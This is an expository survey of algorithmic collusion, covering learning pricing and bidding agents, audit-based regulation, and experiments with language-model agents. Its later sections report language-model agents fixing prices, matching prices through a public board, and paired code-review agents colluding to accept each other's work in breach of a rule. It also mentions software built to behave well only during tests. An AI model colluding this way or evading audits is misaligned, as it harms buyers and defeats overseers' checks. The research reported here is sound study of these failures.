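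To check whether prices were high only because the agents had failed to discover that undercutting was profitable, the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. If both firms are charging 1.78, a cut to 1.62 raises the firm's profit in that round by about 10 per cent. But in the next round the rival cuts its price to about 1.54, and the two prices take several more rounds to climb back. Cuts like this reduced the firm's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and were unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

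Calvano and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to punish undercutting. Agents without memory, which can't punish undercutting, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Agents that gave little weight to the future also earned little more than that.

### Bidders that shade together

Learning bidders can tacitly collude in first-price auctions without remembering past auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning bidders who both value an item at 1 and choose bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The bidders keep one estimate per bid and no record of the last auction. After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price format, the highest possible, and 0.24 in the first-price format.

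This reverses the ranking that Kolumbus and Nisan found for multiplicative-weights agents, but the setups differ in more than the algorithm. Their bidders had values of 1 and 0.5, so the stronger bidder could shut out the weaker one. When both values are 1 and no bid can exceed 0.95, a losing bidder can always gain by bidding more.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the gap between first-price and second-price auctions. One was that agents find it easier to learn a dominant strategy, which only the second-price auction has. But the agents also bid competitively in a format with no dominant strategy, where the winner paid mostly the loser's bid and partly its own. Another explanation was that fewer higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction, so random experiments are more likely to disappoint. Restricting the agents to neighbouring bids removed that difference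 and hardly changed the results. When both agents started at 0.4, the second-price bids climbed back to the top, so they were not high merely because the agents had never come across low bids.

The remaining explanation is based on what a winning bidder learns. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both bid 0.2 in a first-price auction, so each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average.

1. Ana's agent tries 0.25, wins every auction and earns 0.75, so it switches to that bid.
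2. Ben's agent now loses every time. Its estimate for 0.2 falls until it starts trying other bids.
3. If it tries 0.8, it wins but earns only 0.2, and further experiments teach it that a bid just above Ana's earns far more. Its bids therefore come down towards hers, and at some point both agents are bidding 0.25.
4. Each now earns 0.375, which is less than before. Ana's agent hasn't updated its estimate for 0.2 since it left that bid, so 0.2 looks better again. Once both agents happen to return to it, the cycle can restart.

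In a second-price auction, the third step works differently. Ben's agent pays Ana's bid of 0.25 whether it bids 0.3 or 0.8, so it has no reason to lower its bid from 0.8, and Ana's agent can win again only by bidding at least as much. The bids therefore rise and don't come back down. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the agents an artificial tendency to try lower bids, second-price auctions also tended to end below the competitive level. The mechanism also helps explain why first-price revenue was 0.24 and not 0.05, since near the bottom of the range almost every bid an agent tries is higher than its current one.

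Telling bidders what bid would have won restores competition. An agent with this information can work out what every bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. In the fourth step, Ana's agent would see that 0.2 would have lost to Ben's 0.25, so it would have no reason to go back. With this change, revenue in first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when its Ad Manager exchange moved to first-price auctions.

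### Coupling and commitment

These bidders don't remember their rival's last bid, so they can't be following a rule that punishes undercutting. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. An agent that updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken is slow to learn the value of the competitive action. If both agents are slow to learn this, they tend to change their behaviour together. Each then mostly cooperates when the other cooperates and competes when the other competes, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. The effect disappears if the agents explore enough or update all their estimates at once.

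Prices can also stay high when one of the sellers learns well. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of the same good. In the simplest version, neither has any costs, the cheaper one makes the sale, and buyers will pay up to 1. Competition should drive the price almost to zero, but it can stay high if the first seller uses a no-regret learner and the second then draws its price at random in every round from a fixed distribution.

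Under a suitable distribution, the second seller charges more than $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for any $p$ from 0.37 up to 1, and charges exactly 1 in 37 per cent of rounds. The first seller then earns about 0.37 per round at any price in this range, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just under 1 its best choice. Once it has learned to charge that price, it makes the sale only when the second seller charges 1. The second seller makes the other sales at an average price of 0.58, so it also earns about 0.37 per round. Buyers pay 0.74 on average. This mirrors the worst case for a first-price auction, in which two no-regret bidders leave the seller with 0.26.

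The second seller's prices don't respond to anything, so they can't contain a threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a constant share of the monopoly revenue whenever the first uses a no-regret algorithm and the second does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The shares they prove are small, but their numerical results suggest a combined share of at least 0.74. They attribute the high prices to commitment, since the second seller chooses its policy knowing that the first seller's algorithm will adapt to it. If both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, the price in this simple market converges to the competitive level.

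Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects that this isn't collusion, because only one seller is behaving anticompetitively. The learner is responding well to the demand it faces. The other seller could earn almost 1 in a given round by undercutting the learner, and holds back only because of how the learner would react later. The distinction makes no difference to buyers but affects which seller a regulator should pursue. Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to tell market manipulation from bad pricing, and concludes that the rules have to cover both.

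### Testing for punishment

Collusive prices don't require punishment, since memoryless bidders reach them, but Calvano's sellers had memory and may still have learned to punish. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. The forced price cut had the same effect as before, with the rival cutting its price in 1,013 pairs and prices returning to their earlier pattern in 98 per cent.

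Three further tests count against the punishment explanation:

- The researchers forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, much as it did after an undercut.
- They matched agents from different training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. An agent that had learned a general rule for rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting should have managed better with a new partner.
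- They calculated each agent's best possible response to its partner's strategy, allowing it to deviate for as long as it liked. This raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, even though a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

In about nine-tenths of the pairs, prices eventually returned to the same point or cycle from every possible starting position. A return after a price cut is therefore weak evidence that the agents had punished the cut and then stopped. Calvano and colleagues had reported the same property in 92 per cent of their sessions, but read it as a sign that the agents restart cooperation after a punishment. They also noted that small forced cuts led both agents to cut further, which would be odd if prices were only drifting back to their resting point. This shows that prices can fall further before they recover, but not that the low prices deter agents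 from cutting.

The result on profitable deviations is harder to reconcile with the original study. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions both agents were responding optimally at the prices they had settled on, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in 1,024 in which neither agent could gain by deviating. However, they trained their agents differently, for a fixed two million rounds with a fresh random start every 10,000, and repeated the tests under the original stopping rule with only five pairs. The failure with new partners is better supported, because Calvano and colleagues had also rematched trained agents, with learning left on, and saw the profit gain fall from 85 to about 20 per cent before it partly recovered.

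More modern algorithms may be better at learning punishments. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic agents, whose neural networks let them apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. Some runs reached stable high prices within about 50,000 rounds, and in 36 per cent of cases the rival's reaction made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the other cases with high prices, the gain from deviating was usually only hundredths of a per cent. However, these tests covered only one-round deviations. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs passed the same kind of test, although a longer deviation would have been profitable.

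Frick's result also makes the time scale more plausible. If prices change every hour, a million rounds take more than a century, but 50,000 take less than six years. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The study is the best field evidence that algorithms can reduce competition, but its findings fit learned punishment and coupling equally well.

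### Other algorithms

Two identical Q-learning agents are a special case, and collusion weakens when the bidders differ. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids, then varied the bidders. Collusion was fragile when both bidders used Q-learning with different settings, and it didn't appear when a Q-learning agent faced one that used EXP3 or Thompson Sampling, another common trial-and-error learning algorithm. They also simulated bidders whose values vary between auctions, as advertisers' values do, and found no systematic departure from equilibrium.

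Bichler and colleagues offer an explanation other than collusion for why some advertising exchanges reported lower revenue after switching to first-price auctions. Firms that bid on behalf of advertisers often try to maximise the return on each dollar spent, not total profit. When bidders do this and face little competition, a first-price auction brings in less revenue than a second-price auction, even in equilibrium.

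Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, ran a broader comparison in six experiments, each with hundreds of trials of up to 100,000 auctions. The experiments varied the auction format, the number of bidders, reserve prices and the algorithms' settings. They covered Q-learning, contextual bandits (which also use information about the current auction) and budget pacing, which adjusts bids so that a budget lasts. Of the three, pacing is the closest to what large advertising platforms use. The second column gives the effect of more bidders as a share of average revenue.

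| Bidding software | Effect of more bidders | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | 11% | Almost no difference |
| Q-learning, values partly shared between bidders | 12% | Second-price, slightly |
| Contextual bandit, LinUCB | 29% | Second-price |
| Contextual bandit, Thompson Sampling | Smaller, but still the largest factor | Second-price |
| Budget pacing, dual-variable method | 27% | First-price |
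| Budget pacing, feedback controller | 18% | First-price |

The fourfold difference between formats that Banchio and Skrzypacz found seems to depend on particular conditions rather than being a mistake. Rawat's figure in the first row appears to contradict it, but that figure is an average over many combinations of settings, some of which include the full updating that removed the difference in Banchio and Skrzypacz's own simulations.

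Under budget pacing, the tightness of the budgets mattered even more than the number of bidders. Bidders who ration a budget bid low even without collusion, and revenue data alone may not distinguish rationing from collusion. Rawat warns that a platform that mistakes rationing for collusion could switch to second-price auctions and lose revenue. The experiments measure only outcomes, so they can't show which mechanism produced the low bids in each case.

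### Users who choose how much to explore

Exploration can break up collusion, so it matters who sets the exploration rate. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), two users each choose a fixed exploration rate for their own memoryless Q-learning agent and then let the agents play. The games include the prisoner's dilemma, both auction formats and price competition. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium between the users, both earn more than in the competitive equilibrium of the game played once.

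In the proof, one user's agent never explores. If the other agent explores, the first settles on the competitive action and profits whenever the other randomly tries something more cooperative. If neither explores, their payoffs must also exceed the competitive level. Either user can therefore guarantee more than the competitive payoff by turning exploration off, so neither will accept less in equilibrium. The theorem doesn't give the size of this gain, and some of it may come from a rival's random exploration, which few people would call collusion.

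In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, Conjeaud found that users tend to make their agents explore more than is best for the users jointly. An agent that explores more discovers sooner that defecting is profitable, and exploits the other agent before it catches up. This rivalry reduces collusion but doesn't eliminate it. The game between users resembles the earlier meta-games, in which users misreport values or promise payments, except that here their rivalry helps the other side of the market.

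### What a designer or regulator can do

An auctioneer can easily publish the bid that would have won, but this restores competition only if the bidders' software uses it to update its estimates for bids it didn't make. The sellers in Calvano's study could see each other's prices and still charged more than the competitive price. More information also makes it easier for agents with memory to detect and respond to undercutting, so publishing the bid could help more sophisticated algorithms collude.

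Changing the auction format is a less reliable remedy. A second-price auction stops Q-learning bidders from jointly shading their bids, but it let one multiplicative-weights bidder shut out another, and it earned less than a first-price auction from bidders with budgets. To choose the right format, a platform would have to know what software its bidders use, and advertisers can change theirs afterward. Attracting more bidders helped in all six of Rawat's experiments, though a platform can't always do that.

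A regulator could ban pricing algorithms, as San Francisco has done for setting rents, but this also removes algorithms that make a market more competitive. Inspecting source code reveals little about a neural network, and a seller could design software to behave well only during tests. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing the data that the software produces in use. Each seller logs its prices, its sales and the probabilities with which it chose each price. The auditor then

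1. estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices, by the same method that EXP3 uses to estimate rewards;
2. calculates the seller's swap regret for every production cost that seems plausible;
3. passes the seller if the lowest of these figures is below a threshold.

If all sellers have vanishing swap regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the game played once, which Hartline and colleagues regard as competitive.

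As in the earlier four-bid auction, a test for ordinary regret would miss some collusion. Suppose two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two goods are random numbers between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both goods at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It could not have earned more by charging every buyer the same price, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66, which a test for swap regret would detect.

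Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that, even without private information, a seller can lead a mean-based rival into charging high prices for a constant share of rounds while neither has any ordinary regret. Their refined audit also drops a requirement that every seller try every price from time to time. For prices a seller never tried, the auditor assumes the sales figures that would make the seller's regret highest.

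The main weakness is that the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang let two Q-learning agents compete for a million rounds in the market just described. The agents usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. Nobody had given the software a false cost, and its prices happened to suit a firm with higher costs. A regulator could investigate costs separately or require software suppliers to log the cost that each seller enters. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

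The audit may also need an enormous amount of data. The formula for the refined audit requires about 170 billion rounds when there are ten prices up to 1, each used at least 1 per cent of the time, with a regret threshold of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case bound, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only online markets with very frequent sales.

Tightening the test could leave honest sellers with no sure way to comply. A regulator might also want to forbid negative ordinary regret, because a seller with no private information has no obvious way to beat every fixed price. But *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) shows that learning algorithms can't guarantee both vanishing swap regret and the absence of negative ordinary regret.

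Even the existing test fails sellers just because their software is bad. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are easy to get and profit-seeking firms have no reason to avoid them. This argument would be weaker if regulators applied the test to advertisers with budgets or return targets, since Yang, Kumar and Kroer showed that there is probably no efficient algorithm that guarantees even low ordinary regret for all such bidders.

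## Language-model agents as participants

Many software agents now run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a goal and prompting it each round for its next action. In the experiments below, the model itself doesn't change during play. The agent adapts because each prompt includes the history so far, and sometimes notes that the agent wrote to itself. Its behavior also depends on habits the model acquired in training and on the wording of its instructions. Multiplicative weights and Q-learning have no such habits or instructions, so only tests can show whether the theory of learners or the theory of rational players describes these agents.

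### Measured regret

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4 and several other models of the time. Before each round, the model received the loss that every action would have brought in each earlier round, and it gave a probability for each action. It had no instruction to minimise regret. In most tests with random or smoothly changing losses, its average regret fell over time. The same happened when models played one another in six standard two-player games and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Their regret was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms, and occasionally negative.

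The improvement could be slow, however. In a 500-round test with random losses, where the prompt gave only each action's total loss, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as $T^{0.85}$, compared with $T^{0.6}$ for a version of multiplicative weights. If those rates continued, halving average regret would take GPT-4o about 100 times as many rounds, and the algorithm about six times as many. Halving the steering guarantee's limit on average payments would also take longer, about 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 16.

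GPT-4 did poorly on two harder tests. In one, Park and colleagues gave a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the model had given the higher probability, and no loss to the other. A learner can keep its regret low here only by keeping the two probabilities nearly equal. In the other, the better action alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. In both cases, they could not reject the hypothesis that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. GPT-4 did very well when the alternation was exact, because it recognized the pattern and predicted the next loss. It seems to forecast upcoming losses, which often produces low regret but doesn't guarantee it.

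How the history is presented also matters. On a sequence that alternated for a while and then settled, GPT-4 had negative regret when it saw every past round, but much higher regret than the standard algorithms when it saw only totals. Multiplicative weights uses only the totals, so it would have behaved the same in both cases. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies this question in routing games, varying whether the prompt reports payoffs or regret and whether it includes other agents' actions.

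These regret figures describe models that are now old. More recent work examines what explicit reasoning adds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents will eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they update their beliefs about their opponents and learn to respond optimally to them. It examines this in five games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Even if the argument holds widely, it doesn't rule out high prices, because repeated games also have equilibria in which sellers keep prices high for fear of a price war.

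Developers could also train models to have low regret. Park and colleagues proposed a training objective for this. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that training with this objective can lead to smoothed fictitious play, a randomised response to average past play. The proof covers a model with one layer, while commercial models have many.

### Prices and bids

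In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent received the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the round before. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit. They didn't give it the demand function, tell it that its rival was a program, or mention collusion.

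The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One included a repeated reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below a competitor usually brings more sales. With the profitability version, the firms' total profit came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes went above it. With the undercutting version, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. When asked, agents given the profitability version also knew that a lower price sells more, so the difference in results didn't come from a difference in information. Agents given either version reached these prices within 300 rounds, far sooner than Q-learning agents do.

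To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers restarted the runs from an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by an average of 0.05 under the profitability version and 0.025 under the other. The agents' written plans therefore affect their prices. During normal play, agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and this response faded over several rounds.

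An instruction to prefer early profit to later profit should weaken collusion between rational firms, because a future price war then matters less to them. When Fish and colleagues added such an instruction to the undercutting version, the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, charged an average of 1.79 with the profitability version.

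The researchers also ran first-price auctions between two bidders with the same value $v$, the setting in which Banchio and Skrzypacz had found low bids by Q-learning agents. They told some bidders in their instructions that lower bids mean lower payments, and these bidders earned an average of $0.115v$ each per round. Bidders who were told instead that higher bids win more often earned only $0.006v$. The seller collected about 77 per cent of $v$ in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. All the bidders learned after each auction what bid would have won. That information had restored competition between Q-learning agents, but it didn't prevent low bids here. With only 12 runs for each version, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

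### Markets with several models

Real competitors may buy their software from different suppliers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) expanded the market to four firms and used the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Reasoning was switched off or set to the minimum for all of them. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds without communicating.

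The table shows the average profit gain, where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. In cells where the row and column are the same model, all four firms used that model. In the other cells, two firms used each model.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 92% | 73% | 35% |
| Claude | 92% | 79% | 33% | −4% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 33% | 24% | −11% |
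| GPT | 35% | −4% | −11% | −15% |

With one firm per model, the gain was 2 per cent. The gain can be low even when prices are high. In the GPT-only markets, prices averaged 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many customers left that profits fell below the competitive level.

Mixing models didn't generally reduce collusion. Starting prices mattered a lot. All 220 Gemini firms opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude firms opened at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. GPT never stopped adjusting its prices, and two GPT firms were enough to keep most markets from settling. These patterns are only suggestive. After Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, only the fully mixed market differs significantly from the same-model average, and only on one of two tests.

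The agents in the high-price markets were not no-regret learners. If all four firms charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round, and a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs would earn 0.34. Regret is calculated with the rivals' prices held fixed, so every round at such prices adds at least 0.14 to each firm's regret. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the firms stayed at 3.00 and earned about 0.03 each, although the demand formula implies that any one of them could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

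They don't look like rational colluders either, because they rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini firms lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude firms only 18 per cent. DeepSeek firms benefited from this. In markets with Gemini firms, they charged about six cents less and earned more than the Gemini firms by about a quarter of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they paired agents that had different instructions. The agent with the undercutting version charged less and earned more.

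*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that learners without ordinary regret can still sustain arbitrarily high prices in the two-firm version of this market, though only by varying their prices. Learners whose swap regret vanishes belong to the class that cannot collude, provided that rewards differ by some minimum amount.

Agents that can talk may collude openly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each sought its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

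Anthropic also counts the price matching as collusion, but it is weaker evidence than the explicit agreements because firms with identical costs may charge identical prices even when they compete. Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were, how many runs there were or which models played.

Anthropic suggests that agents with the same underlying model collude easily because they behave alike. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to a branch of a software project. But similarity can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Collusion also doesn't require a shared model, since the combination of Gemini and Claude had the highest profit gain in Lee's study.

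### When the incentive changes

A designer may want to undo behaviour that earlier rewards produced. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this outside markets, with pairs of agents that check each other's work on computer code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but no log fits into the 200-character messages, so an agent that obeys must always reject. However, an agent earns 10 points each time it correctly judges whether its partner did the task properly, and accepting usually earns them. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept.

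Many pairs that received rewards began to collude, while pairs that never received them did not. Once both agents had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
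|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends without notice, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward ends without notice, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A no-regret learner could show the persistence in the second and third rows, although it is surprising in a rational agent. When the reward ends, accepting and rejecting both earn nothing, so multiplicative weights would stop changing its probabilities, as the low bidder's agent did in the second-price auction. The penalty only cancels the 10 points for accepting correct work, so accepting keeps its accumulated lead unless faulty work arrives. Rejecting would be strictly better every time only if the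 penalty were larger. Even then, a mean-based learner would mostly keep accepting until rejecting had made up that lead, and Cahyono followed the penalised pairs for only four episodes. The result therefore doesn't contradict the steering guarantee, which requires a strict advantage and many rounds.

Other results don't fit a learner that responds only to rewards. The audit message left the payoffs unchanged but cut GPT-6-Luna's rate from 66 to 19 per cent. Deleting all memory made the agents follow the rule again, whereas multiplicative weights without its records would choose at random. The agents could also change their behaviour immediately. When Cahyono told them that complete logs could now get through and planted faulty work, they rejected it in 133 of 135 cases. A mean-based learner with a single record for accepting would have kept accepting for a while.

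New partners also affected these agents differently from Q-learning agents, whose collusion largely collapses at first when researchers rematch them. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. Without the reward, the newcomers never accepted, but the remaining agents still accepted in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of their verdicts for the three models in the table's order. With the reward still in place, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Pairs of fresh agents colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always did, so a remaining colluder could make no difference for that model.

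Cahyono acknowledges that accepting a summary is a fairly sensible response to a rule nobody can follow, so this behaviour may be easier to sustain than price-fixing. The study also used only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, which may overstate persistence. Cahyono tried two market versions with GPT-6-Luna, but fresh agents in them didn't reliably compete, so there was no competitive baseline.

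### Payments and rules that changed behaviour

A contract is an incentive only if it can change the agent's decisions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* therefore recommends measuring how strongly an agent responds instead of assuming that it does. In several experiments, agents did respond.

Enforcement has worked better than instructions at reducing collusion. Lee summarises a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents chose how much to produce. The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs for each set of rules. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Cahyono cites two other remedies. Liu and colleagues, studying agents that act in physical settings, found that collusion was less common when agents lost a deposit if caught. Collina and colleagues found that a single participant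 with a no-regret strategy can break up collusion among algorithms, so a market may not need every agent to be a good learner.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both employers and workers. The employers could offer enforceable incentives, rely on trust or promise a bonus, and the workers chose how much costly effort to make. The models favoured the enforceable contracts, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to equilibrium. More reasoning may therefore make such agents more like the rational participants of classical theory, but it doesn't necessarily make them more competitive, since GPT-5.2 charged high prices even with a high reasoning setting.

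A designer can also pay whoever operates the model. In the contracts that Sreenivas and Larson studied, the agent was a separate learning algorithm that chose the language model and earned a share of the output's value. The theory of learning agents applies more directly to this arrangement, because the language model doesn't have to respond to the payment.

Auction rules affect bidding even when they don't change the payoffs. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' bids were further from the theoretical prediction in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, but most of the models that didn't bid their true value bid too little. Bids were closer to theory in an ascending clock auction, where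 the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also finds that simple interfaces can steer language-model bidders. It compares sealed bids with a clock auction in which bidders don't see when others leave, and it tests different explanations of the sealed-bid rules. One explanation calls the winner's payment a "price to win" set by the other bids.

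A learner that responds only to rewards would have no reason to treat these two formats differently, because leaving the clock auction at a price of 20 brings the same result as a sealed bid of 20, and honest bidding is only weakly dominant in both. The clock helps because the bidder can ask at each step whether the item is still worth the price, without imagining every possible rival bid. A designer can therefore influence language models through how the rules are presented, without extra payments. But whoever writes an agent's instructions has a similar power. In Fish and colleagues' first-price auctions, one sentence in the instructions moved more than a fifth of the item's value from the seller to the bidders.
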